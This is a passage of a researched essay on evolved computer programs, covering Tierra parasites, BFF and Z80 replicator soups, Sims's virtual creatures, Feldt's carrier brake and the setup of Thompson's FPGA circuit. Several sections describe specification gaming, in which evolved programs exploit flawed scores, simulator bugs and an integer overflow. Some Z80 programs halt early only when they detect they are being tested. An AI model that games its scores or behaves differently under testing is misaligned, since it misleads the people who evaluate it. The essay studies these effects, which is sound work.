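# Complexity, redundancy and unintended solutions in evolved computer programs

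## How a computer program can evolve

A digital organism is a computer program that copies itself with occasional errors and competes with other programs for processor time or memory. Biologists and computer scientists keep populations of these programs partly because evolution in nature is slow and leaves a patchy record, whereas a computer can log every birth. Engineers also use evolution to produce programs that nobody had to write. Evolved programs rarely resemble hand-written code. They are often longer than the task requires, their parts depend on one another in ways that are hard to trace, and several parts may be able to do the same work. Fairly often, they also meet a goal in a way that the person who set it did not foresee.

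Evolution itself needs very little. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three conditions: replication, variation and differential fitness. Something has to make copies of itself, the copies have to differ, and the differences have to affect how many further copies each one leaves. Fitness means the expected rate at which an organism leaves offspring. None of the conditions mentions DNA, or any material at all, so a program can meet them. Here is an invented one, six lines long, for a machine that returns to line 1 after the last line:

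```
1  set i to 1
2  copy line i into the child's memory
3  add 1 to i
4  if i is 6 or less, go back to line 2
5  release the child
6  do nothing
```

The six instructions are the program's genome, the sequence that passes from parent to offspring. Lines 2 to 4 form a loop that runs once for each of the six lines, and each reproduction takes 21 steps.

Suppose the machine makes an error while copying line 4, and the child receives "if i is 5 or less". The child still runs, but its loop stops one line early, so its offspring lack line 6, which did nothing, and need only 17 steps per copy. If every program gets the same share of the processor, the five-line type leaves about 24% more offspring than the six-line type. If memory can hold only a limited number of programs, the shorter type will probably replace the longer one, even though nobody set shortness as a goal. If an error instead changes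 line 3 to "add 2 to i", the child copies only lines 1, 3 and 5, and its offspring cannot copy anything.

Avida, a software platform used in much of the later research, works on the same principle with a richer language. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2017) describes how an organism copies its genome one instruction at a time, and how each error replaces the correct instruction with a randomly chosen one.

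Some biologists do not accept that this is evolution in any sense that matters. O'Neill (2003), in *Digital Evolution*, quotes Francisco Ayala's objection that computers "can give you only what you put in". This assumes that whoever writes a program's rules knows what the results will be, but Lehman and colleagues point out that nobody can predict the outcome of many programs without running them. Richard Lenski, who works with both bacteria and digital organisms, told O'Neill that the programs are an instance of evolution as well as a model of it, though he does not expect them to explain how any particular species arose.

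### Fitness functions and competition for resources

Computer programs can undergo selection in two ways. One resembles horse breeding. The experimenter writes a fitness function, which scores each program, and the computer breeds from those that score best. For a legged robot, the score might be the distance it walks before it falls. Engineers mostly use this method because they want a particular result.

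The alternative is to set no target for what the programs should become and let them compete for something scarce. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray treats processor time as the energy of such a world and memory as its material. *Creativity in Evolution* traces models of this type back to 1957 and calls the selection in them intrinsic, because it arises from the shortage itself. The experimenter still has a great deal of influence through choosing the instructions, the error rate and the rule for which program gets the processor next.

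Many experiments mix the two. Avida's organisms compete for time and space, but the experimenter also gives them extra processor time for performing chosen tasks, usually small logical operations on numbers. Christoph Adami, who led Avida's development, told O'Neill that these rewards were its most important difference from Ray's earlier system.

Suppose the five-line copier acquires four more lines that perform NAND, an operation that returns 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. Copying now takes 33 steps. If the reward for NAND doubles the program's speed, those 33 steps take as long as 16.5 did before, and the longer program narrowly beats the 17-step one. With a slightly smaller reward, it would lose. Some experiments favor long programs further. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) gave each organism energy in proportion to its genome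 length, which offsets much of the disadvantage of being long.

Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops tracking what it was chosen to measure once people put pressure on it. Any score an experimenter writes down is open to this, and breeding from the top scorers for thousands of generations puts this kind of pressure on the score. The law is not absolute, however. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the score as M = G + ξ, where G is the real goal and ξ is the discrepancy between goal and score. They calculate how the average of G among candidates scoring above a threshold m changes as m rises.

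If G and ξ are independent, both follow bell curves, and G varies more than ξ, that average grows roughly as m × a/(a + b), where a is the variance of G and b is the variance of ξ. If a is three times b, about three quarters of a very high score comes from G. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, even though the score becomes useless for ranking the very best candidates. In another of their cases, the discrepancy has a heavy tail, so enormous values are far more common than on a bell curve, and large discrepancies tend to occur with small values of G. The average of G then falls towards zero as the score rises. A simulator fault that is worth more points than any genuine improvement would put a breeding experiment much closer to the second case than to the first.

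### Four meanings of complexity

Whether evolving programs become more complex depends on what counts as complexity. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* (Adami, Ofria and Collier, 2000) quotes the biologist McShea on the evidence from nature: "Something may be increasing. But is it complexity?"

Genome length is the easiest thing to count, but biologists learned to distrust it as a measure of complexity because the amount of DNA in a species has little to do with how elaborate the organism is.

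A researcher can instead count the instructions that a function needs. One way is to find the minimum number of NANDs that could perform the function, since NAND is the only logical operator in Avida's instruction set. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* gives one for NOT, two for AND and three for OR. Another way is to run a knockout test on an actual genome, replacing one instruction at a time with a blank to see which functions disappear.

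Adami and colleagues prefer to measure the information that a genome holds about its environment. A position in the genome holds information if almost any change to it does harm, and none if it can vary freely. The amount of information therefore depends on where the organism lives. In their example, a bacterium's genome has a complexity of nearly a million base pairs in the human nose and close to zero almost everywhere else, because the bacterium cannot survive there.

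The last measure is the range of tasks an organism performs. Fortuna and colleagues count 512 possible combinations of the nine logical operations, including none. Their own index adds up the minimum number of NAND operations required for each task the organism performs, so it reflects both the range of tasks and their difficulty.

Three toy programs show how far these quantities can part company. The machine does the copying for them, and only their tasks matter.

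```
Program A         Program B         Program C
read x            read x            read x
read y            read y            read y
p = x NAND y      p = x NAND y      p = x NAND y
print p           print p           q = x NAND p
(six blanks)      q = p NAND p      r = y NAND p
                  print q           s = q NAND r
                                    print s
```

Program A performs NAND. Program B performs NAND and AND. Program C performs XOR, which returns 1 when the inputs differ.

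| | Genome length | Instructions the hardest task needs | Positions holding information | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, task rewarded | 10 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| B, both tasks rewarded | 6 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| C, task rewarded | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| C, nothing rewarded | 7 | 7 | 0 | 1 |

B has a shorter genome than A but is higher on every other measure. C's hardest task needs more instructions than B's, but C performs fewer tasks. Moving C to a world without rewards leaves the program unchanged but reduces its information to zero. Later copying errors will scramble the program because selection no longer removes them.

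A claim that evolution increases complexity may be true in one sense of the word and false in the others. Adami and colleagues argue for a law of increasing complexity, but only when complexity is measured as information, and only for large asexual populations in a fixed environment. They also say that simple environments produce simple genomes, and that a genome can lose information when its environment changes.

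### Idle code, redundancy and robustness

The six blanks in program A are idle code, because deleting any or all of them would not change what the program does. If A ended with `print p` twice, those two lines would be redundant, because deleting either one would do no harm but deleting both would destroy the function. A knockout test blanks one instruction at a time, so it cannot distinguish idle code from redundant code.

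That limitation has led to misleading measurements. When Lenski and colleagues ran knockout tests on programs that had evolved to perform a function called EQU, which checks whether two inputs match, one genome appeared to need only 17 instructions, two fewer than the shortest program they had written by hand. The evolved genome turned out to be partly redundant, so the test had missed some of the instructions the genome used. Redundant parts don't have to be duplicates, and Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, stresses parts whose functions only partly overlap.

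Mutational robustness is the degree to which a program keeps working when its genome changes at random. Idle code and redundancy affect it differently. If A has no blanks, each copied line has a 1% chance of error, and every error blanks a line, about 3.9% of offspring fail. Adding the six blanks back leaves that figure unchanged, although six out of ten possible errors are now harmless. Adding a second `print p` cuts it to about 3.0%. A high share of harmless mutations is therefore poor evidence of protection unless one also knows how many vital instructions have no backup. Lenski, Barrick and Ofria (2006) note in *Balancing Robustness and Evolvability* that redundancy also has a drawback, since every spare part is something more to copy.

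A neutral mutation leaves fitness the same, and a deleterious one lowers it. Changing `p = x NAND y` to `p = y NAND x` is neutral even though the program uses that instruction. Neutral mutations matter because working programs are rare. Fortuna and colleagues generated about 1.5 billion random Avida genomes, each 100 instructions long, to find 1,000 that could copy themselves. A population that had to jump to a random genome would almost never land on one that works.

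An evolving program can drift through a neutral network, which Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues (2020), in *From genotypes to organisms*, define as a set of genomes of equal fitness connected by single mutations. These sets can be vast. Fortuna and colleagues found genomes that performed the same tasks but differed at all 100 positions, although they could not always find a neutral path between them. Harmful mutations may also lead to new adaptations, and Lenski, Barrick and Ofria left open whether they matter more than neutral ones.

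A harmful change could help because of epistasis, which means that one mutation's effect depends on which others are present. The example is again A without its blanks, in a world that doubles a program's speed for NAND and quadruples it for AND. Replacing `print p` with `q = p NAND p` leaves the program printing nothing and halves its speed. Adding `print q` to the end of the original program instead makes it print an empty value, which earns no speed bonus and takes almost no extra time. With both changes, the program performs AND and runs at twice its original speed.

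Multiplying the separate effects, one half times one, would have given a predicted speed of half the original. *Genome complexity, robustness and genetic interactions in digital organisms* (1999) makes the same comparison for real digital organisms, checking the fitness of multiple mutants against the product of the single effects. In one lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced, a mutation that more than halved fitness was necessary for the large gain that came one step later.

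### Open-ended evolution

Some researchers want open-ended evolution, roughly evolution that keeps producing new adaptations without a fixed target. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) traces the term to 1990s work by Lindgren and by Ray, but its meaning is still disputed. In *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) describe the main disagreement. Some authors require only a steady supply of novelty, while others reserve the term for systems whose complexity can grow without limit. The second definition again raises the problem of defining complexity.

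Novelty alone is a weak test of open-ended evolution. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, discuss a simple system built by Hintze that produces new entities indefinitely, though they are all statistically similar. They therefore ask for "interesting" new kinds of entities, and admit that the word is vague and subjective. Their categories also include major transitions, in which groups of organisms become parts of a larger organism that reproduces as a whole, and evolution of the capacity to evolve. They reached no consensus on how best to classify open-ended evolution.

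*TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated societies of language-model agents, attributes the disagreement to a problem of measurement, because most definitions require researchers to specify in advance what to track, while an open-ended system produces kinds of novelty that nobody specified.

The term "open-ended" is also used more loosely, which adds to the confusion. Lehman and colleagues call selection open-ended when there is no fitness function, which describes an experiment's setup rather than its outcome. An experiment set up this way can still fail to produce open-ended evolution. Adami and colleagues observe that genomes shrink when an environment offers nothing to exploit except faster copying, as they did in Spiegelman's 1960s experiments with RNA molecules that replicated in a test tube. The six-line copier lost its last line for the same reason.

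## Self-replicating programs: from Tierra in 1990 to soups of random code

On the night of March 3, 1953, the mathematical biologist Nils Aall Barricelli seeded the memory of a computer in Princeton with random numbers drawn from a shuffled deck of cards, according to Dyson's *Barricelli's Universe*. The numbers were his organisms. In the version of his copying rule on the Chess Programming Wiki's page *Nils Barricelli*, they sit in a ring of 512 cells, and a number n puts a copy of itself n cells further on. If that cell already holds another number, m, then n makes a second copy m cells from where it started, and so on. A lone number leaves only one copy per generation, so it cannot multiply without others at the right distances. Barricelli built in this dependence on purpose. In his 1954 paper, translated into English as *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes* (2026), he argues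 that mutation and selection alone cannot start a process like biological evolution, and the evolving elements must also enter into symbiosis. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Nils A. Barricelli*, his runs produced unplanned parasites, and dominant types that barely changed for many generations before others suddenly replaced them.

### Tierra

A fixed program outside Barricelli's numbers applied the rule that copied them. Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, wanted organisms whose own instructions did the copying. According to *Four Artificial Worlds*, he designed a simulated computer for them, called Tierra, in the fall of 1989. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) gives several reasons for not using a real machine, including that programs that evolved on one might spread as viruses, and that real machine languages are so brittle that almost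 any random change to a working program breaks it.

Tierra's language has only 32 instructions, and none contains a memory address. Ray instead used templates, short patterns made from two do-nothing instructions, written here as 0 and 1. When a jump comes just before the pattern 0 0 0 1, the machine searches outward in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, 1 1 1 0, and continues from there. If it finds none within a set distance, it ignores the jump and records an error. Ray took the idea from molecular biology, where two proteins interact because their surfaces fit, wherever they are in the cell.

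All the programs share one stretch of memory, the soup, which held 60,000 instructions in most runs. A program can read and run code anywhere in the soup, but it can write only in its own block and in a second block that it reserves for its offspring. Template searches can also continue past the edge of a block. Each program has its own simulated processor, and the processors take short turns. Once the soup is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper begins deleting programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, so the oldest usually go first, but errors move a program up the queue. The reaper frees a dead program's memory without wiping the code.

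Variation comes from faults that Ray built in. The system flips a random bit in the soup about once every 10,000 instructions it executes, and another once every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy. Some instructions also misfire occasionally, for example by adding two instead of one.

Each run started from a single program of 80 instructions, which Ray had written to debug the simulator. This ancestor finds the templates that mark its beginning and end and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It then reserves a block of memory of that size and calls a procedure that copies the genome into it one instruction at a time. The first reproduction takes 839 steps and later ones take 813, because the ancestor measures itself only once. Of the 80 instructions, 48 serve only to form templates, without which the jumps would have no targets.

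### Parasites and hyper-parasites

A flipped bit doesn't change a genome's length, but it can make a program measure itself wrongly. In the ancestor, the template 1 1 0 0 marks the copying procedure and 1 1 1 0 marks the end of the genome. Flipping the third bit of the copying template turns it into a second end marker, halfway along the genome. A program with this mutation calculates its length as 45, so its offspring receive only the first 45 instructions and have no copying procedure.

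A parasite cannot reproduce alone, but it can near an ancestor. It measures itself, stores its location and length in its processor's registers, and reserves a block of memory for its offspring. It then calls the copying procedure, which the processor finds by searching for a matching template. The parasite's own genome contains no such template, so the search continues into the surrounding memory and finds the ancestor's, provided one lies within the search limit, usually 200 to 400 instructions. The parasite's processor then runs the ancestor's code, which copies the parasite because the registers point to it. When the procedure ends, the processor returns to the parasite's own instructions, which release the offspring and begin again.

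The parasite takes no processor time from its host and harms it only by competing for space. It has 45 instructions to copy instead of the host's 80, so it multiplies faster, until hosts become so scarce that most parasites can't find a copying procedure within reach. The parasites' failed calls count as errors and move them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover. With mutation switched off, Ray saw the two populations rise and fall in cycles, like predators and prey.

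Some hosts of 79 instructions resisted parasites. When Ray placed a parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then died out, whereas the same parasite coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor. Ray does not explain which part of the hosts' code protected them. Parasites of 51 instructions occasionally overcame this resistance. Ray tested 15 variants of that length against a resistant host, and only one could persist alongside it.

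Other hosts captured the parasites' processors. The hyper-parasite that Ray describes has 80 instructions and differs from the ancestor in 19 of them. Its copying procedure jumps to the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop instead of returning to the program that called it, so a parasite's processor that enters the procedure stays in the hyper-parasite's code. The loop then measures the hyper-parasite again and writes its location and length into the registers. From then on, the parasite's processor produces copies of the hyper-parasite. Measuring before every copy helped the hyper-parasite capture other programs' processors, but without parasites it would waste a little time, judging by the 26 extra steps in the ancestor's first reproduction.

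Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction and left communities of very similar programs. Among these, Ray found programs of 61 instructions that could reproduce only beside their own kind. To return to its own start, such a program jumps to a template at the end of the neighbor before it in memory, and execution then continues across the boundary into its own code. Ray thinks selection favored this arrangement because it saved space, partly by allowing templates of three instructions instead of four. Programs of 27 instructions later invaded by sitting between two cooperating neighbors and capturing the processor as it passed.

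### When shorter programs won

Whether short or long programs did better depended heavily on how Tierra divided processor time. Let L be a program's length and c the number of steps it spends per instruction copied, so that one reproduction takes c × L steps. Tierra can make each turn proportional to L raised to a power p, which the experimenter chooses. Leaving deaths and copying errors aside, the rate of reproduction is then proportional to

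L^p / (c × L) = L^(p−1) / c

If p is 0, every program gets an equal turn, and doubling the length while c stays the same halves the rate. If p is 1, length cancels out and the rate depends only on c. If p is greater than 1, longer programs have the advantage.

When programs got equal turns on the processor, their genomes shrank. The smallest self-copying program to evolve from the 80-instruction ancestor had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast, according to the University of Delaware Messenger. Ray also ran self-copying programs of 20 different lengths together, with mutation switched off. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest lengths remained. When he repeated the trial with a 45-instruction parasite added, 16 lengths, including the parasite's, were still present after 35 million instructions. Competition for processor time eliminated the longer programs,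 but more slowly when the parasite was present.

When Ray favored long programs, genomes usually grew until they leveled off in the upper hundreds of instructions, though one run passed 23,000. In his size-neutral runs, with p equal to 1, genomes stayed at lengths in the 80s for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within one or two million. This jump is harder to explain, because setting p to 1 removes the penalty on length but doesn't account for a sudden increase.

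*Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* reports measurements from a size-neutral Tierra run in which the organisms grew longer without becoming more complex. The formula also leaves out copying errors, which increase with genome length. At Ray's error rates, an 80-instruction genome picks up fewer than 0.1 errors per copy on average, while one of 1,000 instructions picks up between 0.4 and 1. Two of his communities died out soon after their dominant genome lengths rose to between 700 and 1,400 instructions, probably because hardly any program could still copy itself accurately.

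Even when programs get equal turns, an extra instruction can save more steps than it adds. The ancestor's copying loop copies one instruction, checks whether it has finished and jumps back to the top. A loop that copies two or three instructions before each check and jump takes fewer steps per instruction copied. Programmers call this unrolling a loop, and Tierra's programs evolved it repeatedly. Ray (1995), in *Complex Structures*, compares the results of eight runs that used a revised instruction set and an 82-instruction ancestor. The table lists this ancestor and six of the evolved programs. Its last column is length multiplied by steps per instruction.

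| Genome length | Instructions copied per pass of the loop | Steps per instruction copied | Steps per reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 (ancestor) | 1 | 8.39 | 688 |
| 43 | 3 | 3.33 | 143 |
| 35 | 3 | 3.49 | 122 |
| 26 | 2 | 3.73 | 97 |
| 24 | 2 | 3.96 | 95 |
| 23 | 1 | 4.96 | 114 |
| 26 | 1 | 5.19 | 135 |

The 24-instruction program reproduces in 95 steps, while the best 23-instruction program needs 114, so selection for speed can favor the longer of two programs. Ray ranks the programs by steps per instruction copied, which puts the 43-instruction program first, and he suggests that the longer results may not simply be runs that got stuck short of the optimum. But when all programs get equal turns, speed of reproduction depends on the total steps in the last column, and by that measure the 43-instruction program is the slowest of the eight. It would come first only if turns were proportional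 to length. Running the system for longer brought no significant further change, so this run probably did get stuck.

Ray's *An Intricate Adaptation* (1995) describes the most elaborate unrolled loop, which evolved in a run of 15 billion instructions. The program copied three instructions per pass and took six steps to copy each one, instead of its ancestor's ten. Its genome was 36 instructions long, but it reserved a block of 72. Block size determined the length of a program's turn in this run, so the program got twice the processor time it would have had with a block of 36. The register that counted down the copying therefore started at twice the genome's length, and the loop had evolved to subtract two for each instruction copied. In *Increasing Complexity* (1995), Ray says the code is written in a "mixed up but functional style that no human would use". He considers the program more complex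 than its ancestor, although its genome is less than half as long.

Even so, Ray rejects a general trend towards complexity. In the discussion of *Complex Structures*, he argues that random mutation should favor neither complexity nor simplicity, and that selection often simplifies. Parasitic programs in Tierra lost their copying code. Gut parasites need no digestive system of their own, and some cave animals have eyes that no longer work. Ray accepts that the most complex organisms have become more complex over the history of life, but he thinks this may be because the first organisms were extremely simple. Any move towards complexity therefore produced something new, while later moves towards simplicity added to the many simple organisms that already existed.

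In Tierra, the choice of p could decide whether genomes shrank or grew, which supports him. The amount of shrinkage is weaker evidence, because it also depends on the ancestor program. Ray called his ancestor program "not a particularly clever one", and a wasteful program has a lot that can be removed.

### Programs that nobody wrote

An experiment that begins with a working ancestor also cannot show how self-copying starts. Researchers had tried random starts before 2024. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) includes Andrew Pargellis's 1996 Amoeba system in this line of work and draws a close parallel between Barricelli's numbers and a larger experiment from 2024. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues described that experiment in *Computational Life*. It began with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes.

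The programs used a small language called BFF, in which only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. These move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte between the pointers' positions, and mark the ends of a loop. In each round, or epoch, the computer joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran each 128-byte string as a single program and cut it in half again. Because programs and data share the same string, either half could overwrite the other. The experiment had no fitness function and never added or removed programs.

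The team detected replicators indirectly by measuring what they call high-order entropy, which is the entropy of the individual bytes minus the compressed size per byte. Random bytes score close to zero because they do not compress, while a soup full of copies of a string with many different bytes scores high. In about 40% of 1,000 runs with a small background mutation rate, this value jumped within 16,000 epochs as replicators took over. One replicator was a loop that copied a byte and then moved its two pointers in opposite directions, so the copy came out backwards. The copy still worked because the code was a palindrome.

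Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that these replicators arose mostly through programs rewriting themselves and one another. A hand-written replicator placed in a fresh soup took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs. Without an added replicator, takeovers occurred in only 3 of 1,000 runs in that time, so few soups could have contained a replicator from the start. Replicators still took over in about half of the runs that had no background mutation and a fixed order of pairings.

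Two of the same researchers have since revised that explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that runs each program through repeated rounds of copying, so it can detect replicators that die without spreading. On average, the first replicator appeared after 5 million tested programs in the BFF soup, and after 29 million when programs were drawn from uniformly random bytes. When the researchers made about half of the bytes instructions, random drawing took only 450,000. Also favoring the byte value 64, which makes it easier to place the pointers exactly one program apart, cut this to 94,000.

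Drawing a whole new program each time introduces far more randomness than the soup does, which might make the comparison unfair. Knierim and colleagues therefore also let programs change gradually, with each byte having a 1 in 200 chance of changing per round. With the best mix of bytes, this method still needed only 1.9 million programs to find a replicator. So interaction is not an unusually good way of finding replicators in BFF, though replicators need it to spread.

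The length of the simplest possible replicator seems to strongly affect whether replicators arise. One version of the language Forth allows a one-byte replicator, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write took 60 bytes. No replicators arose spontaneously there or in a variant that needed only 25 bytes. The researchers suspect that length is important but not the only factor. To the extent that length matters, the first replicators will tend to be short because chance produces short ones more often, before selection begins.

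Selection can make replicators longer. In another Forth experiment, all code lay on one tape of 65,536 bytes with no boundaries between programs, and execution began at random positions. Starting in the middle of a replicator usually caused an error. The replicators that evolved tended to have a long stretch of idle code before a short copying loop, which made a random start less likely to cause an error. The extra code also meant fewer copies, so selection favored shorter replicators too.

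### Making room for other work

A self-copying program that spreads well may leave no space for anything else. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (July 2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, studied this with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each, written for the Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s. They divided the population into 32 groups and gave each group a polynomial to calculate. If a program gave the right answer for three random inputs, its chance of interacting with another program rose from 30% to as much as 100%, less a penalty for the time it took. Solving the task did not copy the program, so it still needed its own code to copy itself.

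The first successful replicators used a chain of Load and Push instructions, with each pair copying two bytes. The chain filled all 32 bytes of the program, and the number of solved tasks fell as these programs spread. Later, replicators built around the LDIR instruction took over. LDIR copies a whole block of memory once a few bytes of code have set the source, destination and length. This left most of the program free, and the number of solved tasks rose.

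LDIR replicators eventually replaced Load–Push replicators even without tasks, which Cicala and colleagues attribute to mutational robustness. LDIR programs still copied correctly after random changes more often than Load–Push programs did. Tasks made the changeover much faster, because bytes that the copier did not need could hold code that earned more interactions. When the researchers removed LDIR and two similar instructions, populations evolved an explicit loop that copied one byte at a time. Populations with tasks made this change consistently, while the change was still incomplete after ten million epochs in populations without them.

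Total program length was fixed at 32 bytes, so selection shortened the copying code and filled the freed space with code for the task. The shortened copier still limited performance. In a control experiment where the system did the copying, programs could use all 32 bytes for calculation and solved more of the harder tasks.

Under the time penalty, many programs evolved an instruction to halt as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, some programs halted only during the test. The system placed the test input in a register that always held zero when programs interacted, and the input was zero only one time in sixteen. By checking that register, a program could stop early in nearly every test but keep running when it had a chance to copy itself. This conditional halting became more common as the penalty rose.

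In *Tapes Together Strong* (September 2026), Jha, Cicala and colleagues made every instruction use one unit of energy, including the instructions that do the copying. Each of their 16,384 random Z80 programs had 32 bytes and, in the basic setup, received 24 units of energy per epoch. A program with more energy than its partner ran faster. A special instruction let a program take energy from its partner, but a fifth of what it took was lost.

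Stealing stayed rare. It drained the energy that both partners needed, and a program that took too much could stop both before it had finished copying itself. The energy wasted in stealing does not seem to fully explain the rarity, since thieves made up roughly a fifth of the population whether stealing was 25% or 95% efficient. Tierra's parasites could run a neighbor's code without weakening the neighbor, which let them drop part of their own genome, whereas a thief here had to carry and run an additional instruction.

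Programs evolved code for extra work when the work gained them more energy than it used. In one version, they received free energy only when their reserves fell below a threshold, and could get more by adding two numbers. They solved this task more often when the threshold was lower, and task-solving declined when free energy was plentiful.

Jha and colleagues found more complex replicators when programs interacted only with neighbors on a grid than when any two could interact. When some places supplied more energy than others, populations on the grid still evolved complex replicators, while fully mixed populations remained simple and low in energy. Because genome length was fixed, the study measured complexity as high-order entropy across the whole population. That measure also rises when a population fills with copies of the same program, and programs on the grid resembled one another more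 closely. Some of the reported gain in complexity may therefore reflect uniformity rather than more elaborate code.

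## Evolved creatures and circuits of the 1990s

Tierra's programs only had to copy themselves. Other researchers in the 1990s set physical tasks, such as walking, stopping an aircraft or telling two tones apart, and wrote fitness functions to score each candidate. They tested candidates in simulations or on real chips and robots. In both settings, high scores often came from exploiting a feature of the test that the researcher had overlooked.

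### Falling instead of walking

Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher at the company Thinking Machines, published his virtual creatures in 1994. Each had a body of rigid blocks connected by joints. Its genome was a network of nodes. Each node described a type of block and its joint, and the links determined which block grew from which. A node could link to itself, or several times to the same node, so a short genome could produce a long chain of segments or four identical flippers. The nodes also held sensors and simulated neurons that moved the joints, so the body and its controller evolved together.

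Sims usually worked with 300 creatures at a time. The computer simulated each one for about ten seconds, scored it and kept the best fifth. It then refilled the population with mutated copies of the survivors and with offspring that combined two genomes. A run of 100 generations took around three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors.

To evolve walking, Sims scored creatures by their average speed over the ground. He hoped for legs or snakelike movement. Lehman and colleagues, who collected this and many similar stories from the researchers involved, describe what he got at first: tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some added a somersault to travel further. A rough calculation shows why height paid. If a uniform pole of height h topples about its foot, its center ends up h/2 to one side of where it started. Over ten seconds, that is an average speed of

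(h/2) / 10 = h/20

in meters per second, with h in meters. A four-meter pole scores 0.2 without a single working joint, and doubling its height doubles the score.

Sims kept the speed score and changed the start of the test. Before measuring movement, the simulator switched off friction and muscle forces and let each creature collapse until its center of mass stopped sinking, so a tall creature could not gain speed by falling over. For swimming, Sims gave more weight to speed late in the test, so a single initial push added little to the score. He also measured the greatest distance from the starting point, so creatures that swam in circles scored low.

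Peter Krcah later evolved jumping creatures in a different simulator, and the first two ways he scored their jumps were both flawed. He first scored the maximum height of a creature's center of gravity. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored how far the block that started closest to the ground rose above its starting position. Some of the new creatures appeared to jump almost ten times as high. When he watched them, he saw that they were long, thin poles with a few large blocks on top. They kicked their foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot up into the air.

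The table compares three ways of scoring a jump, in centimeters. The jumper is the size Krcah reported, while the tower and the pole are invented examples, each one meter tall. The jumper, tower and pole all have their center of gravity halfway up.

| What the score measures | Jumper | Motionless tower | Flipping pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest height of the center of gravity | 14.5 | 50 | At least 50 |
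| Greatest height of the block that started lowest | 7 | 0 | Up to about 100 |
| Greatest height of whichever block is lowest at that moment | 7 | 0 | Close to 0 |

Sims had scored jumping by the height of the creature's lowest part. If the simulator identifies the lowest part anew at each moment, as in the last row, the flipping pole scores almost nothing, because its head is near the ground while its foot is in the air. Krcah's second score differed only in that it always tracked the same block.

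### Errors in simulated physics

A better score could not help when the simulated physics was wrong. A simulator moves time forward in small steps, and Sims's early version used Euler's method, which treats speed and force as constant within each step. This causes larger errors when things move quickly. Take a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring, whose energy should never change. At every step, Euler's method multiplies that energy by

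1 + (2πfΔt)²

where f is the number of bounces per second and Δt is the length of the step in seconds. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 48% more energy in one second. At five bounces a second, its energy grows about 12,000-fold in the same time. Some of Sims's swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the free energy drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Sims replaced Euler's method with one that estimates its own error and adjusts the length of the step.

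The collision code also had a fault that let creatures bred for jumping throw themselves into the air by knocking two corners of their own bodies together in a certain way. After Sims patched these faults, his creatures paddled, crawled and hopped by physically possible means. He warned that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any energy leak in a simulator, even one caused by rounding. His *Evolved Virtual Creatures* also includes outtakes in which some of the creatures cheat in unexpected ways.

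Faults of this kind persisted in later simulators. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, by Taylor and Massey, describes rebuilding Sims's system on ordinary PCs and points out deficiencies in off-the-shelf physics engines. Lehman and colleagues describe a soft-robot simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps when a robot had fewer cells. Robots evolved with so few cells, and therefore such long time steps, that their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The force that corrected the overlap then pushed the robot upward. This happened many times a second, so the robots vibrated across the floor. The researchers had to raise the minimum robot size, add damping at the ground and change how the simulator chose its time step.

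A flaw in a simulator can also give a disastrous solution a perfect score. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums to stop the plane quickly without straining the aircraft or the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These solutions produced a force so large that its value no longer fitted in the memory reserved for it and rolled over to zero, as a 16-bit counter does when it passes 65,535, so the simulator recorded no strain.

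Feldt's brake resembles the heavy-tailed case of Goodhart's law, in which the largest errors dominate the highest scores. Braking slightly too hard would lower the score, but braking hard enough to overflow the calculation could receive a perfect score. Feldt became suspicious because success came so early and he could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm. An overflow that gave only a modest advantage would probably have been much harder to notice. The episode led him to propose using evolution deliberately to find faults in software.

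### Thompson's evolved circuit

Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit directly on a physical chip instead of in a simulator. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the experiment. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, which lets software rearrange its circuits. It had 64 × 64 cells, and he used a 10 × 10 corner. Each cell could apply a simple logical function to signals from its four neighbors and pass on the result, or pass a neighbor's signal straight through. The genome was the 1,800 bits that configured these 100 cells. No setting could damage the chip, so Thompson could start from random ones.

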